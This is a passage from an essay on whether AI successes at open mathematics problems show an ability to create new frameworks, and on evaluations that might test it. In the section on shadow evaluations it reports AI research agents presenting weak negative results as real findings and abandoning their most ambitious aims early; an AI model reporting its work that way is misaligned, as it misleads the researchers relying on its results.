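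Announcements like these don't show how often such attempts succeed, because people announce successes but not failures. They also often don't say how much computing they used or how much they guided the system, and part of a solution may already have been in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom make these points in *FrontierMath Erdős*, drawing on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao.

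Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark fixes the problems and the budget in advance. It contains 68 questions associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help, for at most $300. Of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none.

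A broader trial found a similar success rate. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that their best AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. AI systems may have improved between May and August despite the similar rates on Erdős problems. Once systems solve the easier problems, those problems are no longer open, so a later test contains harder ones. Bloom also deliberately picked difficult problems.

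The gap between 97.6% and 3% therefore has several possible causes. Every Tier 4 problem already had a known answer, whereas nobody who tried the Erdős problems had solved them, and some may be impossible to prove with current methods. Tier 4 requires only a final answer, while an Erdős solution must be a proof that passes Lean's checks. The $300 limit probably matters too, since ProofCouncil spent $951 on Guth's problem alone in June and still failed.

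Astra's low score shows that near-perfect scores on hard problems with known answers are a poor guide to how often a system will solve open ones. Solving even two of these problems is impressive, and the low score is not evidence that Astra reasons worse than mathematicians. They had not solved the problems either, and $300 would pay for very little of a mathematician's time.

This is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems can create frameworks. Both tests provide the statement to prove, so neither measures the ability to choose a question. The remaining Erdős problems may need new concepts, or only a longer search with familiar methods. Comparing the eventual solutions could help distinguish these explanations. If systems with larger budgets find proofs that combine known techniques, the low score was mostly due to too little search. If the problems are solved only after someone introduces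 a new theory, and the systems can't devise one themselves, that would be evidence against Premise 3.

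## Framework creation and problem solving

Some of the remaining Erdős problems may need a new theory. To judge whether an AI system could supply one, we need standard criteria for what counts as a new theory, which mathematicians don't have.

### Four grades of framework creation

Framework creation, or devising a new body of definitions, questions and methods, shades into more ordinary work, so it helps to distinguish four grades:

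1. *Choosing among existing frameworks.* A mathematician decides to treat a question about distances as a question about algebra.
2. *Adapting a framework.* She changes known definitions or methods so that they work on a new kind of object. Three systems did this in First Proof's second batch when they adapted Schwartz's proof about Möbius bands to surfaces made of triangles.
3. *Introducing a definition inside a proof.* She needs a concept that the problem doesn't mention, so she makes one up.
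4. *Building a theory that others take up.* Her definitions let other people ask and answer questions of their own.

Only theory-building creates a framework in the full sense, though the lower grades require some of the same judgment.

Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, discusses an old puzzle that shows how a definition can grow into a theory. The city of Königsberg had seven bridges linking four pieces of land, and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece of land except where the walk starts and ends needs an even number of bridges. All four had an odd number, so no such walk exists. Euler's new concept was the number of bridges at each piece of land. It became part of what is now graph theory as mathematicians studied other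 networks of points and lines and asked new questions about them, such as how many colors are needed to color the points so that no two linked points share a color.

According to Asvin G., a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, a good concept replaces many steps with one, helps with a family of problems, breaks hard problems into parts that people can check, raises new questions, and connects fields that seemed unrelated. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) adds a social test, whether other mathematicians incorporate the framework into their own work. Adoption can be slow. Hermann Grassmann published much of what is now linear algebra in 1844, and hardly anyone read it for decades. If nobody has adopted an AI system's definition after a few months, that is only weak evidence that the definition is bad.

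Framework creation is different from both novelty and difficulty. Nobody has ever multiplied most pairs of 50-digit numbers, but the answers would give mathematicians nothing new to think about. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colors are enough for any map included a computer check of 1,482 cases that took over a thousand hours. That check was far beyond any person, yet it added no concepts. Euler's idea about bridges did add concepts, even though a child can understand it.

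Framework creation is harder to separate from the combination of known ideas, because some combinations are frameworks. Chemists knew the atomic weights of many elements, and that certain elements behaved alike, before Dmitri Mendeleev put the two facts together in his periodic table. He used gaps in the table to predict the properties of undiscovered elements, including gallium. So when an expert says that an AI-written proof only combines known ideas, we still need to know what other people can do with the combination.

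### Three contributions to the Poincaré conjecture

First Proof gives the Poincaré conjecture as an example of what its own tests leave out. On the surface of a ball, one can shrink any loop of string to a point without lifting it off the surface, but on the surface of a doughnut, a loop that goes through the hole gets stuck. Among finite surfaces without an edge, the sphere (or a stretched or dented version of it) is the only one on which every loop can shrink to a point. In 1904, Henri Poincaré asked whether the same is true for three-dimensional spaces.

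Around 1980 William Thurston conjectured that there is a standard way to cut every finite three-dimensional space without an edge into pieces that each have one of eight kinds of geometry. The Poincaré conjecture is a special case. Thurston proved his conjecture for a large class of spaces, which gave people a reason to believe the rest. He also gave mathematicians a new kind of solution to look for, since they could now hope to settle a question about loops by finding the right geometry.

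Richard Hamilton supplied a method. In 1982 he introduced the Ricci flow, a process that gradually changes the shape of a space:

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g describes distances in the space, t is time, and Ric(g) measures how the space curves. The flow tends to even out curvature, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. A round three-dimensional sphere of initial radius r₀ stays round and shrinks, with r² = r₀² − 4t, so a sphere of radius 2 vanishes at t = 1. Hamilton proved that a space whose Ricci curvature is positive everywhere becomes steadily rounder. Other spaces can develop thin necks that pinch off. He proposed cutting the necks and restarting the flow, but he couldn't rule out some shapes that would have prevented this.

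Grigori Perelman completed the program in three papers in 2002 and 2003. He defined a quantity he called entropy, which never decreases during the flow, and used it to rule out one of the troublesome shapes. He then showed how to cut the necks safely. When every loop in a space can shrink, the flow makes the whole space vanish in a finite time, which is possible only if the space began as a sphere. He also proved Thurston's larger conjecture.

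Perelman's achievement was mostly at the third grade. Others had stated the problem, given reasons to think the answer was yes and proposed a method, but he had to invent concepts to make it work. An AI system that did the same would have shown extraordinary ability, but we still wouldn't know whether it could have thought of Thurston's question or Hamilton's flow.

### Theorems, understanding and puzzles

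In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Thurston argued that we should ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one of the ways they do it. He recalled that when he studied how to divide spaces into layers, he proved one result after another and wrote them up tersely, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. Later, in his work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many people went on to use it. By his standard, a system that produced many correct proofs could still contribute less than someone who taught others a better way to understand the subject.

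Timothy Gowers defended problem solvers in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000). He distinguished mathematicians who solve problems mainly to understand mathematics better from those who seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He thought the profession undervalued the second group, of whom Erdős was the best-known example. The general ideas in their fields are often rules of thumb. For instance, if the best example of some structure seems likely to be evenly spread out, it is worth choosing one at random. An AI system could contribute an idea like this to an Erdős problem without coining a term, so someone who looked only for named definitions would miss it.

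Outside mathematics, the usual reference is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a paradigm, a shared framework that determines which questions make sense and what counts as an answer. Occasionally, when puzzles go unsolved for long enough, scientists replace the paradigm. Urbain Le Verrier's work shows how different these activities are. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, he used Newton's theory to work out where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune. He then tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed does not exist. Le Verrier's great skill at solving puzzles within Newton's framework did not help here because the framework itself was the problem, and the oddity was explained by Einstein's new theory of gravity.

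Kuhn's account fits mathematics imperfectly, because Euler's theorem stayed true when later mathematicians changed the field. Kuhn also gives some support to Premise 3, the claim that solving set tasks represents or brings with it the rest of the work. He argues that scientists discover a paradigm is failing by trying hard to solve puzzles within it.

### The argument and three objections

The case against inferring framework creation from success at proofs has three premises:

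1. Whoever sets a problem supplies the concepts needed to state it and the test of success.
2. Someone who creates a framework has to choose the concepts and decide what would count as success.
3. Success at a task is direct evidence only of the abilities that the task requires.

Success on set problems is therefore not direct evidence that a system can create frameworks. The argument doesn't show that the system lacks this ability, since it might have acquired both abilities together, as many mathematicians do. We would need other evidence to know.

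One objection to the first premise is that some problems seem to require concepts the solver wasn't given. Suppose someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a plain 8-by-8 board and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying one arrangement after another reveals almost nothing. But if we color the squares like a chessboard, each domino must cover one square of each color, and the missing corners are the same color. That leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them. Asvin G. argues that no amount of cleverness about placing dominoes would have led to this proof, because the solver has to introduce color.

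The objection is partly right, and Perelman's entropy is a more impressive example. But Asvin G. overstates how often a new concept is strictly necessary. A computer could rule out every arrangement on a board of this size, and for Königsberg it would have to check only 7! = 5,040 orders of crossing the bridges. We need the concepts when we want an answer for all boards or all cities. Even then, a language like Lean already lets a prover introduce definitions, and one could in principle replace each defined term with its meaning and get a much longer proof. A solved problem is therefore evidence of a new concept only if someone reads the proof and finds one. The problem also still supplies a test of success, since a definition is good enough once it leads to a complete proof, whereas Thurston had no such test when he was deciding what to conjecture.

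Another objection is that devising concepts may itself be a search, guided by how useful a concept is or how much it shortens proofs. If so, the difference between solving problems and creating frameworks is only one of degree. Gowers offers a way to think about this in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a paper in which nine mathematicians discuss an AI-written proof. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints that experts would need in order to reconstruct it, roughly as

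difficulty = 2ᵏ + t

where k is the length of the shortest sufficient set of hints, in bits, and t is the time needed to finish the proof with their help. An expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. With 20 bits that is about a million, and with 40 bits about a trillion. On this view, a mathematician who invents a concept has found a long or very surprising hint. Gowers thinks that any ability people still have and AI lacks is almost certainly a matter of efficiency.

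He may be right, but a search needs some way to score what it finds. A program can check a proof at once, whereas the value of a definition depends partly on problems that nobody has posed yet. Asvin G. makes a related point about compression. When Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers with what is now called the Riemann zeta function, he summarized the known pattern of primes and also made it natural to ask where the function equals zero, a question that would be very awkward to state in terms of primes alone.

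Researchers might find partial substitutes for a score. Asvin G. suggests, for example, having a program look for structures that recur across proofs, turn them into definitions, and measure how much shorter the proofs become. If this produced good theories, the difference would indeed be one of degree. But the program would have succeeded by practicing making definitions, so its record at proving statements it was given still wouldn't have been good evidence that it could do this.

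A search can also find a useful concept without anyone recognizing its value. Marc Lackenby of the University of Oxford and his colleagues worked with Google DeepMind on conjectures linking two areas of topology, the study of shapes that can stretch. One conjecture was false because it left out a quantity. According to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the AI had already detected that quantity, but the team had dismissed it as noise.

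The third objection is that most mathematicians never build a theory either, and Kuhn says much the same of scientists. General reasoning competence means reasoning as well as people who do such work, so it seems unfair to require an AI system to match Thurston. This is a good objection to making theory-building a minimum standard. It is weaker against the lower grades, because ordinary researchers regularly choose between frameworks, adapt them and introduce small definitions. They also choose their own questions. Theory-building still matters to the claim that AI could replace mathematicians as a profession, because the profession needs some people who can do it.

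### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but the corners of two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side give five.

For large n, Erdős used a square grid. Each point in the middle of a grid has 12 others at distance 5, such as the one 3 steps across and 4 up. If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1. Erdős chose better distances in larger grids and got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance 1, where c is a positive constant. The extra part of the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks toward zero as n grows, and he conjectured that the extra part must do so in every arrangement.

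The model refuted the conjecture by proving that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the improvement would be invisible in any set of points that one could draw.

The proof generalizes Erdős's grid. Each grid point is a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There are many richer number systems of this kind, called number fields. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its elements (two for a + bi). Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the natural approach is to fix a number field and take ever larger numbers from it. That gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever field one picks, so there seems to be no reason to pursue it. The model instead kept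 the size of the numbers fixed, let the degree grow, and used known results to show that suitable fields exist.

The nine mathematicians verified the argument, published a shorter version, and traced its crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, writes that the result shows number theory is more relevant to such problems than people suspected, but that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for it. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find one and had thought of letting the degree increase, but this struck him as a "very scary dynamic" that often fails. Arul Shankar regards the proof as evidence that models can have original, ingenious ideas.

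These judgments are compatible. The model chose a framework that most people working on the problem didn't use, and adapted it in a way that experts had missed or avoided. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed only a few fairly short hints, such as to look for a counterexample and to try fields of increasing degree. There is also some evidence that other systems could have found the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working offline in the harness of that name, arrived at the same central construction during a run with 15 rounds of exploration. By then, the harness's builders knew that the conjecture was false and that the problem was therefore worth the effort.

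The proof has passed a small part of the test for theory-building, because other people have used it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that researchers adapted its main technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. But Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two closely related problems, including the three-dimensional version of this one. The technique is valuable because it settled two conjectures, but as theory-building it falls far short of Hamilton's flow.

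### Erdős problem 1196

A month earlier, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, had used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 6, 10 and 15, in which no number divides another. The sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in such a set can't exceed a certain limit. Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that this limit approaches 1 as the smallest number in the set grows, and ChatGPT proved it.

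The proof takes less than a page, according to Physics World. Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto had it translated into Lean and certified automatically, as Castelvecchi reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026). The strategy surprised specialists because earlier attempts had begun by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability, while the model worked in Erdős's original terms. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of taste and convention. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting", a description he would not apply to earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

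The model's main achievement here was choosing a framework, which is the lowest grade of framework creation, though experts had failed at it. Terence Tao observed that the solution implicitly establishes a link between numbers and probability. If that link helps with other problems, the proof will have led to a new concept. The model didn't point out the link itself, but it had been asked only for a proof, so this doesn't show that it couldn't have noticed it.

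### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's September claim about fluid flow is much bigger, and its history resembles that of the Poincaré conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that it can. In the company's example, a smooth force pushes a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while the total energy stays finite. This is one of the outcomes the institute's official statement accepts as a solution.

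The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), most researchers were using computer-assisted methods when Martínez-Zoroa developed a different approach in his 2021 dissertation. He and Córdoba build an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions and combine them into one that blows up. By 2023 they had got this to work for fluids without friction, but the combined force still had to be made smooth to satisfy the institute's conditions.

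If OpenAI's proof is right, its system did that. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Their role was like Hamilton's, and the AI system's was like Perelman's. It is not yet clear whether the system also invented something comparable to Perelman's entropy, since Quanta Magazine reported on the day of the announcement that mathematicians would need time to understand the new proofs. Finding a smooth force may have required a new concept or a very long search with existing ones. About 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars.

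People also made some of the decisions. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing rumors that others had solved a Millennium problem. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can blow up. When the agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, the staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff used another AI tool to pass the best ideas from one group to the next.

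GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, which gives mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem. However, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the paper and the code differ in places. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted at the time that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

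There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just used AI to solve a related problem, also by building on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes was similar to theirs, but that Bubeck denied any influence. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. The dispute affects how much credit the system deserves for its proof, but matters less for framework creation, because both teams worked within a framework that people had built.

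In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts. It soon withdrew the three that had no Lean proofs. The number of manuscripts measures the system's productivity, but not whether it builds theories, since all 722 could answer questions people had already posed. A better sign would be a definition that is introduced in one manuscript and that many later ones rely on, especially if mathematicians began to use it too.

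### Whether AI will soon build theories

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) sorts AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and argues that no AI system has yet developed a substantial new framework to solve a problem. The Navier–Stokes claim came later, but on the evidence so far it fits the same description. François Charton, who works for a company that applies AI to mathematics, went further in May and told Physics World that theory-building was "completely out of reach right now". His opinion is more credible because his employer would benefit if the opposite were true.

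Others expect this to change quickly. Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The Schneier essay also predicts that AI will become capable of this kind of creativity, probably "sooner rather than later". Many cautious remarks about AI and mathematics have become outdated. In 2025 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that no system had yet produced anything interesting that mathematicians didn't already know. Shortly before OpenAI's September announcement, The Decoder described the Millennium problems as still far out of AI's reach. But these remarks were mostly about solving problems. Their failure is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't prove, but a weaker reason to expect new theories from AI, unless the two abilities develop together, which is disputed.

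Some philosophers think that the emphasis on proofs was a mistake from the start. In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. He argued that it would be a disaster for mathematics, because the essence of the subject is inventing concepts and methods, which people do while looking for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), who discuss Rav in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics, and that some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable. The unit distance proof makes it hard to maintain Rav's further claim that automated provers could not have new ideas. It does not undermine his main argument, because a system could still, like his oracle, give correct answers that teach people very little.

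AI systems may also create few frameworks because they seldom need them. Asvin G. suggests that people rely on concepts because they are bad at computation. A mathematician can hold only a few things in mind, so she looks for a definition that shortens the remaining search. A system that can run 10,000 agents for days may solve the same problem while relying less on concepts. If so, the lack of AI-made theories would be weak evidence that AI can't make them, and the ability might appear only on problems too large for brute-force search.

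To show what such mathematics might lack, Asvin G. imagines a 10,000-page Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is correct but contains no idea anyone can reuse. Alpöge's Lean proof from November may be a real example. If the code proves what it is supposed to, mathematicians will know that the hypothesis is true but will still have to find out whether the millions of lines contain an idea they can reuse.

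## Evaluations that separate problem solving from wider competence

Searching a finished proof for a reusable idea is slow and shows only what a system happened to produce. A direct test of whether a system can come up with such ideas would be better, but no established one exists. When Abouzaid and colleagues published First Proof's second batch in June 2026, they wrote that discovering interesting conjectures and the right definitions is "at least as important as the work of proving such conjectures", but they had no concrete proposals for measuring how well AI systems do this.

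One difficulty is that a question like "What should geometers study next?" has no correct answer to compare responses with, whereas referees can check a proof against the statement it is meant to prove.

The value of an idea may also take a long time to become clear. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and Henri Poincaré did not prove a corrected version until 1895. Judges in 1760 might have seen only a neat claim with exceptions, but by 1895 the formula had helped to start a new branch of mathematics.

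Expert judges also disagree, even about ordinary research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI judges may be no more consistent. For *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) had three models rate several discovery systems. On whether Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes new definitions, Claude Opus 4.6's rating was no, Gemini 3.1 Pro's was yes and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro's was partly.

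Five kinds of evaluation get around some of these difficulties.

### Removing the specification step by step

A tester can start with a well-specified problem and take away a little of the specification at a time. The city library's loan software could provide four versions of a task:

1. Write a function that calculates due dates and passes these tests.
2. Write a function that calculates due dates, given a description but no tests.
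3. Too many books are coming back late. Do something about it.
4. Make lending work better.

At every step, librarians who don't know who did the work decide whether they would adopt the result. Experienced engineers attempt the same tasks, because people also do worse when a request is vague. Suppose the success rates are as follows:

| | Tests given | Description given | Complaint given | Aim only |
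|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 80% | 45% | 20% |
| Engineers | 85% | 80% | 70% | 55% |

The model's score falls by 70 points and the engineers' by 30. Most of the model's extra loss comes between the description version and the complaint version, where the solver first has to work out what the problem is. Testing only one version would not have shown this.

The method can mislead because a vague request has many reasonable answers. A model might sensibly shorten the queue at the loans desk when the librarians wanted reminder messages. Letting the solver question a librarian would reduce this problem. The tester should also try the model with and without instructions to ask questions first, since a few sentences of instructions made a large difference in the medical conversations described earlier. GDPval's test with less context had no human comparison, so the drop in the model's performance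 is hard to interpret.

### Rediscovering a known framework

Another approach is to hide from a system a framework that people already value, and see whether the system reinvents it. Evaluators can then compare its result with the original framework, whose importance is already established.

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, did this with homology, the framework that repaired Euler's formula. Homology uses algebra to describe the shape of a surface with three numbers. The first, b₀, counts its separate pieces. For an ordinary surface in one piece, such as a sphere or the surface of a doughnut, b₁ is twice the number of holes and b₂ is 1. The corrected formula is

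V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂

A sphere gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and a doughnut gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, the same as the picture frame.

The system had to find both sides of this equation and a meaningful relationship between them. Its data were many spheres, doughnuts and other surfaces, each divided into triangles. Two matrices (tables of numbers) recorded how the corners, edges and triangles of each surface fit together. The system received the dimensions of the matrices and their rank and nullity, two standard quantities from linear algebra, but not V − E + F or the three b numbers. It could combine what it received using arithmetic and the logical words "and", "not" and "implies".

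One agent proposed statements, using a program that searches for formulas to fit data. It succeeded if an automatic prover could prove its statement and the statement passed some checks for triviality. A second, "skeptical" agent controlled how much attention the first paid to each surface, and received a penalty if the first succeeded. Both agents learned by reinforcement learning. Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows results for the simplest data, which contained only spheres and doughnuts.

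| Version | Statements made | Containing V − E + F | Containing b₁ | Share of proven statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search alone | 750 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full system | 410 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for provable statements | 750 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No skeptical agent | 389 | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |

Only the full system related the two sides as the task required. It also succeeded on harder data that included surfaces made of several pieces. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that concepts emerge from the interaction of conjecture, proof and changing data. The table supports this better for b₁ than for V − E + F, which the three trained versions found equally often. The formula search on its own was untrained and used random settings, so its failure mainly shows that an unguided search does not work.

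The experiment tests whether a system can form a definition after someone else has chosen the data and the vocabulary, and that choice was a large part of the original discovery. Each b number is a nullity minus a rank, and the system had both. For a tetrahedron, b₁ = 3 − 3 = 0. Aggarwal and colleagues concede that the great breakthrough was realizing that this kind of algebra describes shape, and that their experiments may not fully control for it. But they believe they have essentially met a challenge from the mathematician Michael Harris, who suggested giving an AI system Euclid's axioms and waiting to see whether it rediscovered V − E + F. Those axioms are a much less helpful starting point than prepared matrices.

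The full system also produced V − E + F in only about 10 of its 410 statements. People who already knew the formula could pick these out, but someone in 1758 would have had to notice that they were more interesting than the other 400.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a far more ambitious test of training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly suggest training a language model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with those people made later.

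Success at the 1911 test would be excellent evidence of framework creation, provided that neither the training data nor the prompt leaked the answer. A modern preface to an old physics book could reveal it, and so could a prompt that told the model to reconsider gravity, since choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use, and the model might simply be weak. The testers should first check that it can solve the set physics problems of the time. If it solved them as well as the physicists of 1911 but made no progress toward a new theory, that would be evidence against Premise 3.

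Even then, the model might have built a different framework of equal value. Barkeshli and colleagues compare the history of mathematics to evolution, in which chance events can change what comes later. A grader who looked only for Einstein's equations would miss such an alternative.

### Scoring definitions by what they make easier

If a definition is good because it helps with other work, a computer may be able to measure the help without knowing which definition to expect. Barkeshli and colleagues discuss two measures. One scores the efficiency of a theorem:

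efficiency = complexity of its simplest proof / length of its statement

One measure of a proof's complexity is the total length of all the statements in it. Dividing this by the length of the theorem's statement gives the theorem's efficiency, which is high when quoting a short statement saves repeating a long proof. A theorem that takes 20 symbols to state and 2,000 to prove has an efficiency of 100, while one with a 200-symbol statement and a 400-symbol proof has an efficiency of 2. A good definition can raise a theorem's efficiency by shortening its statement.

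The other measure comes from research on libraries of computer programs and applies directly to definitions:

utility = cost of the library − cost of the definition − cost of the library rewritten with the definition

Suppose a library of proofs takes 10,000 symbols. A new definition takes 50 symbols and shortens the library to 9,200. The definition's utility is 10,000 − 50 − 9,200 = 750.

Mathematical definitions build on one another, which can shorten proofs enormously. Barkeshli and colleagues cite a finding that the longest proof in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, takes about 600 lines but would take about 10¹⁰⁴ lines if written in Lean's most basic terms.

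Definitions can also slow a prover down, because each one gives it more options to consider. If a proof has D steps and the prover has b options at each, a simple search takes about bᴰ attempts. With 10 options and 12 steps, that is a trillion. If a definition adds an eleventh option but cuts the proof to 8 steps, the search falls to 11⁸, or about 214 million attempts. If it doesn't shorten the proof, the search grows to 11¹², about three times the original number.

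Researchers could test whether a system's definitions enable new proofs as well as shortening old ones. They could set aside 200 problems before the system proposes any definitions, then give a separate prover the same budget with and without them. If the prover solved 60 problems without the definitions and 78 with them, the definitions probably helped. A further run with an equal number of ordinary lemmas instead would show whether the concepts mattered or any extra material would have helped as much.

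DreamCoder and Lilo already work this way. They look for recurring patterns in their solutions to programming tasks and turn these patterns into reusable functions. Barkeshli and colleagues regard such systems as proof that automated discovery is possible in principle, though the systems work in narrow domains.

All these scores reward help with problems people already have, but they miss the new questions that Asvin G. values in a concept. Euler's formula would probably have scored badly in 1758, when there were few proofs for it to shorten. A system trained on such a score might also learn to produce convenient abbreviations that nobody would call ideas. A high score is therefore good evidence that a definition is useful now, but a low score does little to show that it will never matter.

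### Open research questions and expert judges

The most realistic approach is to give a system a research question and have experts assess what it produces. Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 but not yet made public. They call the method a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question and six days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models, money for computing and full use of the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work.

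The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But the authors gave the agents' papers overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The highest mark on any single criterion was 3 out of 4, for the originality of one paper.

The agents lacked judgment about how to pursue those directions. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. They usually responded by adding caveats to the paper when they should have redesigned the research.

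This is some of the most direct evidence against Premise 3, because the same agents succeeded at the programming but failed at the research it was meant to support. But the test covered only two papers, and the reviews were not blind. The authors knew that an AI agent had done the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The AI reviewers also repeatedly rejected the work, which makes this bias a less likely explanation for the result. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, and better instructions might fix some of the failures, such as stopping early. The test also supplied the question, so it couldn't measure whether the agents would have chosen a good one.

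Blind review removes one bias, but developers can still report only their successes. In 2025, a conference workshop received three papers written by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That result is easy to interpret because the number of submissions is public. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a less open developer that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰) and could leave out the rejections. Organizers can prevent this by requiring developers to register every submission in advance.

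Judges who are both blind and expert are harder to find, because the people who know most about a question have often worked on it themselves and may recognize which paper a human wrote. One solution is to have other specialists review the papers blind, then ask the original authors for a separate report.

### Following what practitioners adopt

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest tracking citations to measure how much people go on to use a concept that an AI system discovered. This measure relies on practitioners' choices, so no panel has to judge the concept in advance. Researchers would register a system's definitions and conjectures when they appear, along with some by people in the same field and year, and count later papers that rely on them, excluding papers that only mention a definition.

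An old program called Graffiti shows both the promise of this method and its main weakness. Graffiti proposed inequalities between properties of graphs, such as the number of points and the longest distance between any two of them. It tested these conjectures against a collection of examples but could not prove them. The conjectures led to many published papers, so mathematicians found some of them worth studying. But people had chosen the properties Graffiti could use, so the adoption of its conjectures shows that they were valuable but not how much of that value came from the program.

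Publicity can also distort the count, since mathematicians are more likely to hear about a definition from OpenAI than about one from an unknown researcher. And the results may take decades, so adoption is more useful for checking other evaluations than for assessing a new model.

### Crossing abilities with formats

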